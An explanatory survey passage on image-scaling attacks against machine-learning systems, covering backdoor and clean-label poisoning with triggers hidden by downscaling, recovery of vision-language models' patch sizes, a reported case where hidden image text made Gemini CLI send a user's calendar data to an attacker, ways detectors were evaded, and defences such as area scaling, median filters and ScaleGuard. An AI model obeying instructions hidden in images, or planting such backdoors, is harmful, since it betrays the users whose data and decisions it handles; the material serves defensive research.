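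Quiring and Rieck ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. The images are 32×32 pixels, the same size as the network's input, and did not need shrinking, so the researchers enlarged them to 256×256 and used TensorFlow's bilinear resizer to reduce them again. They trained on 40,000 images and repeated the experiment with each class as the attacker's choice.

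The backdoor worked almost perfectly once the attacker had altered 5 percent of the training data, and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not reduce the success rate, whether the attacker hid it only in the images submitted to the finished classifier or in the training images as well. The attack left some unusual noise in the corner, which a person checking the images quickly could easily miss.

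An attacker would choose between these two variants based on who might look at the images. If a company pays an outside firm to train its network, the firm controls the training data and needs to hide the trigger only later, when the company could notice black squares in misclassified images. An insider who can tamper with the data but not with the training needs to hide the trigger in the training data instead. For example, the insider could hide a trigger in training pictures of road signs and later activate the backdoor by putting a real sticker on a sign, which would not require a scaling attack.

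Scaling does not hide the false labels that BadNets relies on. A reviewer who sees a picture of a truck labelled "frog" will suspect a mistake even if the black square is invisible. The second method avoids this problem because it leaves every label correct. In this clean-label attack, which Shafahi and colleagues developed, the attacker picks one particular image that the finished network should misclassify, such as a photograph of a dog. The attacker then blends a faint copy of the dog into many training pictures of cats:

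*X′* = 0.3 · *Z* + 0.7 · *X*

Here *Z* is the dog photograph, *X* is a cat picture and *X′* is the poisoned version. After training on enough of these blends, the network classifies the unaltered dog photograph as a cat.

Without a scaling attack, a reviewer can see a faint dog in the cat pictures. Quiring and Rieck used the clean cat picture as the source image and the blend as the target, so that the dog appeared only after downscaling. Across 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes, this reduced the success of the poisoning only slightly. It also hid the tampering better than in the backdoor experiment, because the black square had required large changes in one corner, while the faint dog required small changes across the whole picture that looked like very fine noise.

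Quiring and Rieck also tried two automatic detectors, both of which enlarge the resized image again and compare it with the original file. One compares the number of pixels at each brightness, and the other also considers their distance from the centre. Neither reliably detected the hidden backdoor, because the square covered too little of the image to change the totals much. The clean-label attack changed more of the image. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the brightness detector caught 94.5 percent of the poisoned images and the other detector caught 48.2 percent. However, both detection rates fell sharply when the attacker matched the target image's brightness values to those of the source.

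The experiment's image sizes favoured the attacker. Shrinking images from 256 pixels to 32 per side gives a ratio of 8, one of the whole-number ratios at which TensorFlow's bilinear method acted like nearest neighbour at the time, so only one pixel in 64 affected the result. Real photographs come in many sizes, so an attacker who could not choose their dimensions would often face less favourable ratios.

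Poisoning a public collection would also be harder than poisoning one company's data. The attacker has to guess the resizing method and output size that future developers will use, while a company insider can easily look them up. Developers whose settings differ from the attacker's guess will train on something close to the harmless source images. Many training programs also crop each picture at random before resizing it, which would disrupt most scaling attacks.

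### Probing vision-language models

The cloud and poisoning experiments targeted classifiers, where the worst direct outcome is a wrong label. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It is trained to follow instructions and may follow one that appears inside an image, even if the user did not write it. Planting instructions in material that a model processes is called prompt injection. A scaling attack can make such an instruction readable to the model but not to the user.

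The attacker still needs to know how the system resizes images. Most vision-language models divide an image into square patches and convert each patch into one unit of input. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered the patch sizes by showing models a six-by-six grid of coloured cells and asking how many cells there were along each side. People can answer this at a glance, and the models often answered correctly too, except at certain cell sizes.

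The failures occurred when the cells lined up with the patches. If a cell is a whole number of patches wide, every patch lies inside a single cell and contains only one colour. Without boundaries inside patches, the model loses its best cue for counting cells. As the cells get larger, accuracy therefore drops at intervals equal to the patch size. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7, accuracy dropped at cell widths of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, which implies patches 14 pixels wide. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the interval was 16 pixels. The method also recovered the published patch size of Qwen3-VL, an open model.

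This simple version works only if the system leaves the image at or near its original size. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed no regular drops, which suggested that it resized every image to one fixed size. Hu and colleagues then placed the grid in the top left corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is *L* pixels wide and the system resizes it to *S* pixels, a cell of width *D* shrinks to *D* · *S*/*L*. With patches *P* pixels wide, the drops should come at intervals of

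*T* = *P* · *L*/*S*

On a canvas of 448 pixels, the drops came every 14 pixels, so *S*/*P* was 448/14, or 32. Canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels gave intervals of 15, 16 and 17, which confirmed the ratio. But a ratio of 32 fits both an input size of 448 with 14-pixel patches and an input size of 512 with 16-pixel patches.

Hu and colleagues tested the candidate sizes by resizing images to each one before submitting them, then comparing the model's answers with its answers to the original images. Resizing an image to the system's own input size should change the answers least, because the system then has no resizing left to do. Among the images for which only one of 512 and 448 reproduced the original answer, 512 did so for 320 images and 448 for 109. The margins over the other two candidates were similar. They concluded that GPT-4o received images of 512×512 pixels and divided them into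 16-pixel patches.

The full procedure took about 48,000 queries for each configuration, compared with 150 for the search by Xiao and colleagues. Hu and colleagues used that many to get precise statistics, but the drops were already visible with a sixth as many queries, which cost roughly $10 to $50. The method assumes that the system does not crop the image and treats its width and height alike. It may produce no result if the system resizes images randomly or crops them according to their content.

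Knowing the sizes to which each system resized images also helped with ordinary adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues designed these examples on three open models and submitted them to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Their standard attack made GPT-4o give the attacker's chosen answer for 78.5 percent of 1,000 images. Adapting the attack to GPT-4o's resizing raised its success against GPT-4o to 86.5 percent but lowered its success against Claude 3.7 from 13.5 to 4.5 percent. Adapting it to Claude 3.7's resizing instead raised its success against Claude 3.7 to only 18.5 percent.

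For a scaling attack, the difference between fixed and flexible input sizes matters more. A model with a fixed input size shrinks every large image. For example, a 4096×4096 file would give a scaling ratio of 8 for GPT-4o. A model that keeps images near their original size gives an attacker much less to exploit. However, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, warns that the software around such a model may still shrink large uploads.

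Trail of Bits identified the resizing method, which Hu and colleagues' technique does not do, by using test patterns that included checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, and slanted edges. Different resizers leave different flaws in these patterns. Suppose an image has alternating black and white bands two pixels wide, with the black bands in the middle of each group of four pixels. Shrinking the image to a quarter of its width with area scaling gives an even grey, because each output pixel averages two black pixels and two white ones. OpenCV's bilinear method uses only the middle two, so it gives solid black. Bicubic and Lanczos scaling can also leave faint halos along sharp edges because some of their weights are negative. Trail of Bits could usually identify both the method and the particular implementation from the patterns.

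### Hidden instructions in Gemini and other assistants

Trail of Bits used this information to attack several products built on Google's Gemini models. The most serious demonstration involved Gemini CLI, a program for using Gemini from the command line. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but an instruction became readable in the smaller version that the model received. The program showed no preview of that version, so the user could not see the instruction. The model followed it and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The program did not ask the user to confirm this.

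The theft depended on a configuration setting as well as the hidden text. Trail of Bits had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI systems access to outside tools. Zapier's default configuration for this connection set an option called *trust* to true in Gemini CLI's settings file, so Gemini CLI ran every Zapier action without asking the user first.

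Google acknowledged the research but said that the risk arises only if users manually switch off safeguards, according to a short news summary by AllMind. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, since the permissive setting was Zapier's default, not Gemini CLI's. But someone who follows a tool provider's standard setup may not realise that it switches off a safeguard.

The attack image came from Anamorpher, an open-source tool that Trail of Bits released with the report. The attacker starts with a picture that has large dark areas. In those areas, Anamorpher alters the few pixels that the resizer weights most heavily, except where the letters should be. The areas still look dark at full size, but downscaling turns the background red and leaves the letters black, so the text stands out.

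Trail of Bits also got scaling attacks to work on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's website for developers) and Genspark (an AI assistant from another company). Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image rather than the smaller one that the model received, so a user who checked the image there would have been falsely reassured.

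The report describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. The abstract of the company's later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), mentions unauthorised tool use on Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. Neither source gives success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) reported success in 87 to 91 percent of trials against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they used only 20 images, and their abstract gives the rate as 84.5 percent.

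### Text that becomes readable only in a small copy

Anamorpher's images depend on a resizer that gives a few pixels most of the weight. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, instead used busy pictures, such as dense leaves or woven fabric, in which broad light and dark areas form letters that are hard to make out among the fine detail. Shrinking the picture removes the detail and leaves the letters.

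Averaging all the pixels does not stop this, because the letters are part of the average. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues on 100 images, area scaling reduced the attack's success rate only from 68 to 67 percent. Anti-aliasing therefore offers little protection here, although it works against attacks that rely on skipped pixels.

Zhao and colleagues made the pictures with an image generator guided by a black-and-white template of the text. They kept the pictures in which Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, could read the text at 64×64 pixels but not at 512×512. They then trained the generator further on these pictures and repeated the process.

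The main test combined 30 hidden texts with 10 types of scene, giving 300 cases. Zhao and colleagues gave each picture to four closed commercial models, once at 512×512 and once at 64×64, and asked what text was visible. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the answers for the hidden text without access to the pictures. An attack counted as successful if the hidden text appeared in the answer for the small version but not the large one.

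| Model | Best existing generator | Zhao and colleagues' generator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.33% | 60.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.33% | 57.67% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.67% | 62.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.00% | 54.33% |
| Average | 41.08% | 58.75% |

The pictures were finished before any of these four models received them, so the method does not require access to the model under attack. The existing generator, QR-Monster, was built to blend patterns such as QR codes into ordinary scenes. It was not trained to hide text at one size and reveal it at another, so it is a fairly weak attack tool.

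The effect depends heavily on extreme shrinking. Average success fell from 58.75 percent at 64×64 to 17.68 percent at 128×128, 6.85 percent at 224×224 and 5.60 percent at 336×336. Some of this decline follows from the definition of success. As the small version approaches 512×512, the two pictures become more similar, so a model is less likely to read the text in only one of them.

Zhao and colleagues describe the reduction to 64×64 as a stress test and do not assume that commercial systems shrink images that far. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o doesn't. If GPT-4o takes images at 512×512, it would receive these pictures at full size, where the text is hard to read. The attack would then need other software to shrink the picture first, such as a website that creates thumbnails.

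The study also did not test whether people could see the text. A model's failure to read it at full size is weak evidence that people would fail too, and people can often make out this kind of hidden picture by squinting or stepping back.

A model may read a hidden instruction without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures on web pages and had two models operate the pages as agents that could click buttons and take other actions. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67 percent of cases, compared with 37.33 percent in the baseline condition. But it took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00 percent of cases, compared with 2.33 percent at baseline. GPT-4o took such an action in 3.67 percent of cases, compared with 1.67 percent at baseline. With 300 cases per condition, these differences amount to five extra harmful actions for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o.

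## Preventing and detecting scaling attacks

Defences against scaling attacks either stop the hidden picture from appearing or detect the attack image so that the system can reject it. Prevention is easier to analyse than most defences in machine learning because a small set of known weights determines how a resizer behaves.

### Resizers that use every pixel

Quiring and colleagues set two conditions for a secure resizer. The kernel should be at least as wide as the scaling ratio (σ ≥ β), so that the resizer uses every source pixel, and should weight all pixels in its window evenly. Area scaling meets both. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods meet only the first, but their overlapping windows also hinder an attacker.

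Reading every pixel takes time, which may matter in a system that must react immediately. Weighting them evenly also blurs the image and can remove detail that the network needs. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, point out that switching an existing system to another resizer may mean replacing software libraries, accepting lower accuracy or retraining the network.

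A robust resizer weakens the hidden target image but does not remove it. Suppose an attacker prepares a light grey image for nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4 and darkens one pixel in each 4×4 block from 200 to 40. Area scaling averages each block to 190 instead of 200. If the attacker prepares the image for OpenCV's bilinear method, which reads four pixels per block, the result is 160. The target remains faintly visible. Quiring and colleagues found that these traces were too weak to make the VGG19 classifier report the target's class, but they sometimes stopped it from recognising the source image.

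An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, is a harder test. Attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods had been easy to see because they changed so many pixels, so Quiring and colleagues limited the changes. They let the attack alter two pixels per window freely and the rest by at most 10 levels. In tests on 120 image pairs with scaling ratios between 4 and 5, the attack never succeeded against bilinear scaling. It succeeded once against bicubic scaling, but that image showed obvious traces of the target.

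This is because, at a ratio of 4, the two pixels with the largest weights in Pillow's bilinear window together carry about 44 percent of the total weight along one axis. Turning both from 200 to black lowers the output by only about 88 levels, and the small changes to other pixels add little.

The original attack works on rows and columns, so it does not apply to area scaling, which averages rectangular blocks. Quiring and colleagues wrote two attacks for area scaling. One spreads small changes over a whole block until its average reaches the target value. The other changes as few pixels as possible by setting them to black or white one at a time. Lowering the average of a 16-pixel block from 200 to 40 with the second attack requires changing 13 pixels.

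Both attacks produced the target's class every time, but neither hid the target. The average PSNR between the source and attack images was 8.6 dB for the first attack and 6.7 dB for the second, far below the 15 dB minimum for a successful attack. The second attack usually changed about half of the pixels. Even the images that needed the fewest changes, about 28 percent of pixels, no longer looked like the source.

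An attacker could also look for a source image that already resembles the target when scaled down. For the 100 best matches, the averages rose to 16 and 12 dB. Although 16 dB is just above the limit, the researchers could still see the target in every image. Area scaling therefore resists attempts to hide an arbitrary picture well, although many different images still share the same block averages.

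### Repairing pixels before resizing

Some developers cannot change the resizer, or need the classifier to recognise the original picture despite the attack. For these cases, Quiring and colleagues designed a filter that repairs the image first. Their selective median filter works as follows:

1. Work out which source pixels the resizer will read, using the resizing method and the two image sizes.
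2. Place a window around each of these pixels, twice as wide as the horizontal scaling ratio and twice as high as the vertical one.
3. Ignore every pixel in the window that the resizer will read, since the attacker may have altered it.
4. Replace the pixel under repair with the median (the middle value) of those that remain.
5. Resize the repaired image as usual.

At a ratio of 2, the window is 4×4. In the example below, a nearest-neighbour resizer reads the four pixels in bold, and the attacker has darkened them.

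| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 198 | 201 | 199 | 202 |
| Row 2 | 200 | **40** | 203 | **52** |
| Row 3 | 197 | 199 | 201 | 200 |
| Row 4 | 202 | **44** | 198 | **47** |

To repair the pixel with value 40, the filter excludes the four bold values and sorts the other twelve: 197, 198, 198, 199, 199, 200, 200, 201, 201, 202, 202, 203. The two middle values are both 200, so 40 becomes 200. To keep the value at 40, the attacker would also have to darken seven of the twelve clean pixels, and the dark patch would be visible at full size.

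A faster version, the selective random filter, copies a randomly chosen pixel from the window instead of calculating the median. The result is noisier.

Quiring and colleagues applied both filters to the attack images that had previously worked, and none was still classified as the target. With the median filter, VGG19 gave the source image's original prediction for 99.6 to 100 percent of the attack images, depending on the library and scaling method. With the random filter, it did so for 88.1 to 97.7 percent. On ordinary images, the median filter preserved the correct prediction in 98.9 to 99.6 percent of cases and the random filter in 89.1 to 98.0 percent. For a service that receives few attacks, the main effect of the random filter would be lower accuracy on ordinary images.

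The computation the median filter needs grows with the square of the scaling ratio. On a 2.4 GHz server processor, area scaling and both filters were much slower than plain nearest-neighbour scaling, but the filters took only about a tenth as long as running VGG19. VGG19 is a large network, so the delay would matter more with a small, fast one.

In the adaptive test, the attacker also rewrote neighbouring pixels so that the filter would return the attacker's value. The median filter resisted the attack until the attacker could change about 40 percent of the pixels in each window, and the random filter required even more changes. Rewriting even 20 percent left clear marks, and participants in a user study noticed the vast majority of the attacks on the median filter. Quiring and colleagues also proved that their attack on the median makes the fewest possible changes, but only for non-overlapping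 windows. The filter's windows overlap, so the evidence for its strength is partly experimental.

### Detecting attack images

Prevention gives no sign that anyone has attempted an attack. Detection can reveal an attacker who is still active or find poisoned files in a training collection. Detection also suits a proprietary system whose resizer the operator cannot replace. But the operator has to decide what to do with a rejected image, which is difficult if the image is the next frame from a car's camera.

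The simplest detector, similar to those Quiring and Rieck tried on poisoned images, enlarges the resized image back to its original size and compares it with the original file. An ordinary image will be blurred but recognisable, while an attack image will have turned into the target. For example, an attacker targeting a nearest-neighbour resizer might alter two pixels in a light grey row of 200s to give 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200, 240, 200. The resizer shrinks this row to 40 and 240, and copying each value four times gives 40, 40, 40, 40, 240, 240, 240, 240. The mean squared error between the two eight-pixel rows is 10,200. For an unaltered row of 200s, it would be zero.

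*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines this check with two others and takes a majority vote. Its threshold for the mean squared error was about 1,715, while ordinary images averaged about 219. The second check uses a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in a small block. This tends to bring out the hidden picture, so the filtered image differs sharply from the original.

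The third check uses the frequency spectrum, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. An attacker alters pixels on a regular grid, which adds bright spots to the spectrum. Kim and colleagues counted the bright spots and treated two or more as a sign of attack.

The thresholds were set on one image collection and tested on another, with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images. The vote was right 99.9 percent of the time when the thresholds were set using examples of the attack, and 99.8 percent when they were set using only ordinary images. Checking an image took less than 174 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

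These results only partly held in a broader test. In the 2023 detection study, Quiring compared old and new detectors on ImageNet photographs with varied scaling ratios, using vulnerable scaling methods from OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. Each detector's threshold allowed about 1 percent false alarms. Half of the test images were ordinary, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Detection method | Accuracy, whole picture replaced | Accuracy, small square added |
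|---|---|---|
| Position of spectrum peaks | 100.0% | 81.0% |
| Strength of spectrum peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging, mean squared error | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Filter comparison in separate patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Minimum filter, structural comparison | 85.2% | 49.8% |
| Counting spectrum peaks, as in Decamouflage | 50.0% | 50.0% |

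Counting peaks failed because ordinary pictures can have several, for example when they show the regular pattern of a car's radiator grille. Quiring made the check more precise by calculating where a scaling attack would produce peaks, so that peaks elsewhere can be ignored. If an 896-pixel row shrinks to 224 pixels, the altered pixels repeat 224 times across the picture, and the peaks appear at multiples of 224 from the centre of the spectrum. The new detectors measure either how strong the spectrum is at the expected positions or how close the nearest strong peak is to each one.

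The last column of the table shows the harder case, in which the attacker changed only a black square of 225 pixels in the downscaled picture, less than half a percent of its area, as a hidden trigger for a backdoor. Comparing whole images barely picked up such a small change. Comparing them patch by patch worked better but still caught only about 54 percent of the attacks. The best detector had an accuracy of 89.8 percent with 1.1 percent false alarms, which means that it caught about 81 percent of the attacks. A multicoloured square was harder still to detect, and the best detector's accuracy on it was 78.8 percent.

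Quiring then let the attacker adapt to the detectors that had performed best, and they proved easy to evade. Adding peaks to the spectrum reduced the position detector's accuracy to 61.9 percent for whole-picture attacks, while 99.3 percent of the attack images still produced the target's class. The images lost some brightness and contrast, and their average PSNR fell from 23.5 to 19.4 dB. For the small square, weakening the peaks to a fifth of their strength reduced the strength detector's accuracy from 87.1 to 48.5 percent with almost no effect on the backdoor.

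Methods that compare pixels should be harder to evade. Enlarging the shrunken image uses each of its pixels several times, so an attacker can't keep the hidden picture from showing in the enlarged copy. A median-filtered copy is as hard to manipulate as the filter itself. However, Quiring inferred this from how the methods work and from earlier tests of the filters, without running new attacks on the methods. An attacker might also spread a trigger over several patches to escape the patch comparison.

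Some ways of comparing pixels are less safe than others. Quiring and Rieck showed that an attacker can defeat a comparison of brightness totals by making the totals match. Quiring recommends combining frequency and pixel-based detectors and using them alongside prevention. False alarms also limit detection in large services. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would flag 10,000 of every million ordinary uploads.

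### Hiding an adversarial example instead of a picture

These defences are meant to counter attackers who hide something recognisable, either a whole picture or a visible mark such as the black square. The changes in an adversarial example can be much fainter. At the 2022 ICML machine-learning conference, Gao and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide such changes in the pixels the resizer reads, exploiting the resizer and the network at once.

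In some black-box attacks, the attacker sees only the system's final label. Such an attack typically begins with an image that the system misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the wrong label. To choose each step, the attacker adds many patterns of random noise, notes whether the label changes and estimates the best direction. If a resizer reads only one pixel in nine, most of this noise has no effect.

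Gao and colleagues instead generated the noise at the network's input size and transferred it back to the large image. An exact transfer would require solving a full scaling attack for each noise pattern, so they approximated it with a single gradient calculation. For a linear resizer, this spreads each noise value over the source pixels in proportion to their weights. The approximation was almost as effective as the exact transfer, probably because the noise was already random.

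The main test used 672×672-pixel ImageNet photographs and a standard classifier with 224×224 inputs. The table shows results for HopSkipJump, one of the two attack methods. The change is the median size of the alteration, adjusted for image size, and the success rate is the share of images misclassified with an adjusted alteration of at most 1.0.

| What the attacker targets | Change, 10,000 queries | Success | Change, 20,000 queries | Success |
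|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.78 | 33.0% | 0.94 | 53.0% |
| Network and undefended resizer | 0.45 | 74.0% | 0.28 | 90.0% |
| Network and resizer with median filter | 1.24 | 39.2% | 0.68 | 67.0% |

The figures without a defence are close to a best case for the attacker, because the images were shrunk by a factor of exactly 3 with OpenCV's bilinear method, which acts like nearest neighbour at that ratio.

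The last row shows that even with the median filter, the attacker did better than by attacking the network alone. Changing a median by a large amount requires changing about half the pixels in the window, but small changes to a few pixels can shift it slightly. In the 4×4 example above, changing the two clean pixels of value 200 to 199 lowers the median from 200 to 199. Because the median often stays the same when a single pixel changes, Gao and colleagues also had to adapt the attack to the filter. Without this adjustment, the success rate after 10,000 queries was only 19 percent, so the filter does hinder attackers who don't adapt to it.

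The three detection methods from Decamouflage also failed. The hidden changes were too small to stand out when the image was shrunk and enlarged or passed through a minimum filter, and they left no extra peaks in the spectrum. The attack therefore defeated four of the five defences tested, including the median filter. The median filter still blocks the original scaling attack, but an attacker can use a protected resizer to make ordinary adversarial examples less visible. The newer detectors remain untested against this attack, because Quiring left it out of the 2023 study on the grounds that it depends on the network.

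Only one of the five defences, the random filter, survived. It is equally likely to copy any pixel in a window, so on average it turns any resizer into area scaling. Gao and colleagues also attacked OpenCV's area method and Pillow's bilinear method with full knowledge of the network. Adversarial examples still worked, but no better than against the network alone. Because the random filter reduces accuracy, a robust resizer is usually the better choice.

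The joint attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image-analysis service. With 3,000 queries per image, at a cost of $1.18, it raised the success rate from 21.8 to 51.7 percent within a fixed limit on changes to the image. In the slides for their conference talk on *The Interplay Between Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Systems*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) sum up the lesson as "Fix bugs, not attacks." The bug here is the resizer's uneven use of pixels, which neither the median filter nor the detectors fix.

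### Defences for vision-language models

Area scaling barely affected the pictures in which Zhao and colleagues hid text. The four other simple alterations they tested, including a median filter and a slight blur, worked no better and left the attack's success rate at 67 to 69 percent.

They then built ScaleGuard, a detector that looks for text instead of suspicious pixels. It reads the image at 512×512 and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. If text that is missing from the large version appears consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the image. Zeeshan and Satti had suggested similar checks in 2025 but had not tested them.

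On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent, and it rejected none of 70 comparable clean images. Zhao and colleagues also retrained their image generator on eight images that the detector had missed. On 40 new images from this generator, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 42.5 to 15.0 percent. They tried only one round of adaptation, and a persistent attacker could run many more. ScaleGuard also has to read each image ten times, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay.

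*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested defences against instructions in images, but not against scaling attacks. In the most consistent defence, a separate model extracted all the text from the image and passed it to the main model along with the image and the user's request. The best version reduced attack success rates on three models from 47, 47 and 85 percent to 21, 6 and 5 percent, against attacks that had not been adapted to it. For a scaling attack, the extractor would need to read the resized image, since the instruction may be unreadable in the original.

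### Choosing between the recommendations

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, or one of their filters if area scaling's even weighting would harm later analysis. Trail of Bits considers it unreliable to look for the least vulnerable resizing method and prefers to avoid downscaling altogether and limit the size of uploads. If a system must transform an image, it should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Above all, text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

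The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Trail of Bits warns that scaling attacks are not restricted to nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, and the hidden-text pictures that survive area scaling support this. But Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling because it removes the weakness exploited by attacks that rely on a few heavily weighted pixels. Limiting the size of uploaded images also helps meet their condition that σ ≥ β, by reducing β instead of increasing σ. If a network takes 224×224 images and the service accepts nothing larger than 448×448, β never exceeds 2, and even OpenCV's bilinear method reads every pixel. Nearest neighbour would still skip three pixels out of four at that ratio. The limit would also reject most phone photographs, or force users to shrink them first with software that might have the same weakness.

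A preview of the resized image could expose both pixel-based attacks and the pictures made by Zhao and colleagues. People who check training data could also benefit from reviewing the resized images. A preview protects a system only if someone looks at it, so a robust resizer is more useful for a moving car or an automatic moderation filter.

For an assistant that can send emails or read a calendar, requiring user confirmation matters more than the choice of resizing method. Confirmation would have interrupted the theft of calendar data in the Gemini CLI demonstration however the program resized images, and it also protects against visible instructions. It does not help when the harm is a classifier's wrong label.

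## Differences between images that resizing erases

The reverse of a scaling attack is also possible: two images that people would label differently can reach the network as identical arrays.

A resizer that halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs turns both (100, 100) and (140, 60) into 100. An image filled with the first pair is plain grey, and one filled with the second has fine vertical stripes. Both shrink to the same plain grey image, so the result can't be used to tell whether the original had stripes.

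Resizing can erase a whole picture. *Gamma error in picture scaling* (hoea, 2010), a report by a user of the KDE desktop software, describes a photograph of the Dalai Lama that turned into a grey rectangle in the file manager's preview. The photograph's maker had chosen neighbouring pixels whose stored values average to the same grey everywhere. People could still see the face at full size because the eye blends light, and stored pixel values are not proportional to light. On a typical screen, a pair of pixels with values 200 and 0 looks from a distance like a grey of about 146, although the stored values average 100. Another user replied that someone had made the image deliberately to defeat resizers that ignore this effect, which an attacker could also do.

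### Changes that cancel out

For one row of pixels, a resizer is a table of weights *K* that turns the row *x* into the shorter row *Kx*. If someone adds a list of changes *v* to the row, the output becomes

*K*(*x* + *v*) = *Kx* + *Kv*

If *Kv* = 0, the changes disappear, and *v* is called a null vector of *K*. For the averaging resizer, every multiple of (1, −1) is a null vector, including (40, −40), the difference between the two pairs above.

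Overlapping windows make null vectors harder to find but do not remove them. When Pillow's bilinear method halves an image, it weights four neighbouring pixels by 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, then moves along by two pixels. If the changes (1, −3, 3, −1) line up with one of these windows, they cancel in every window that touches them:

- The window that covers all four changes gives (1 − 9 + 9 − 1)/8 = 0.
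- The window to its left covers only the first two and gives (3 − 3)/8 = 0.
- The window to its right covers only the last two and gives (3 − 3)/8 = 0.

Adding 20 times this vector to a row of 120s produces 140, 60, 180, 100, and the output is still 120 throughout. The vector also cancels under Pillow's bicubic method at this ratio. Pillow shrinks the rows before the columns, so a change that vanishes in the first step does not affect the second.

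Null vectors always exist when an image shrinks, because the output has fewer pixels than the input. Reducing a row from 896 pixels to 448 gives 448 equations in 896 unknowns, which leaves at least 448 independent solutions. Whole-number solutions also exist, because common resizers store their weights as whole numbers. Pillow's resizer, in *Resample.c*, multiplies each weight by 4,194,304 and rounds the result, a technique called fixed-point arithmetic. Equations with whole-number coefficients have solutions in fractions, and multiplying these by a common denominator gives whole numbers. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, proved that every fixed-point downscaler has such null vectors if the image is wide enough.

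### Why some changes do not fit

Some null vectors are far too large to use, because an 8-bit pixel can change by at most 255. Suppose an output pixel combines two source pixels with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. In exact arithmetic, (2, −1) is a null vector. But Pillow would store the weights as 1,398,101 and 2,796,203, and the second number is one more than twice the first. They have no common factor, so the smallest whole-number null vector becomes (2,796,203, −1,398,101).

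The bilinear and bicubic weights for halving an image avoid this problem because fixed-point arithmetic can store them exactly. For halving with Lanczos, Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that every null vector away from the image's edges contains a change of at least 63,150. At a ratio of 1.5, this minimum exceeds five billion for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos scaling.

Solving the equations in decimals and rounding the answer does not work either. For example, 20.4 times the vector above is (20.4, −61.2, 61.2, −20.4), which rounds to (20, −61, 61, −20). In the right-hand window, this leaves (61 − 60)/8, or an eighth of a pixel level. The resizer often removes such a remainder when it rounds its output, but sometimes the remainder changes which whole number a value rounds to. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried 72 rounded solutions, and none produced identical arrays. About 1 percent of the 602,112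 output values differed each time.

They therefore searched directly for whole-number solutions in windows of 32 neighbouring pixels. A null vector that fits in 8-bit pixels can have a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most 255 · √32, or about 1,440, so if every null vector in the window is longer than that, none fits. For each method, the table gives the largest change in the best null vector found.

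| Method | 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 3.01× | 4× | 6× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (box) | No result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | Ruled out | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicubic | Ruled out | 3 | 13 | Ruled out | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lanczos | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Unresolved | 35 | 16 |

In the table, "ruled out" means only that there is no exact null vector, a change that cancels completely before the resizer rounds its output, as Cakiroglu and colleagues note. Rounding can still erase a difference. At a ratio of 1.5, Pillow's ideal bilinear weights are 3/9, 5/9 and 1/9 for one output pixel and the reverse for the next. When correctly placed, the changes (1, −5, 8, −5, 1) cancel under these ideal weights and leave at most three parts in 4,194,304 under the stored weights. Adding ten times these changes to a row of 120s gives 130, 70, 200, 70, 130,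 and every output pixel still rounds to 120.

Any downscaler must map many large images to the same small image, because there are far fewer possible small images than large ones. It does not follow from this alone that people would label any of those large images differently from one another.

### Pairs built for vision-language models

Cakiroglu and colleagues built AliasForge to study the mistakes of vision-language models, not to attack them. They wanted to know whether a mistake came from poor reasoning or from visual information that never reached the model. The program builds pairs of images for which missing information is certain to be the cause.

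In the main test, each pair had one image with two horizontal bands and one with three, so a statement about the number of bands was true of only one image. Each band consisted of fine vertical stripes made by repeating a null vector. For a bicubic resizer that shrinks images from 896 to 448 pixels, the stripes changed pixel values by up to 60 levels, which is easy to see at full size.

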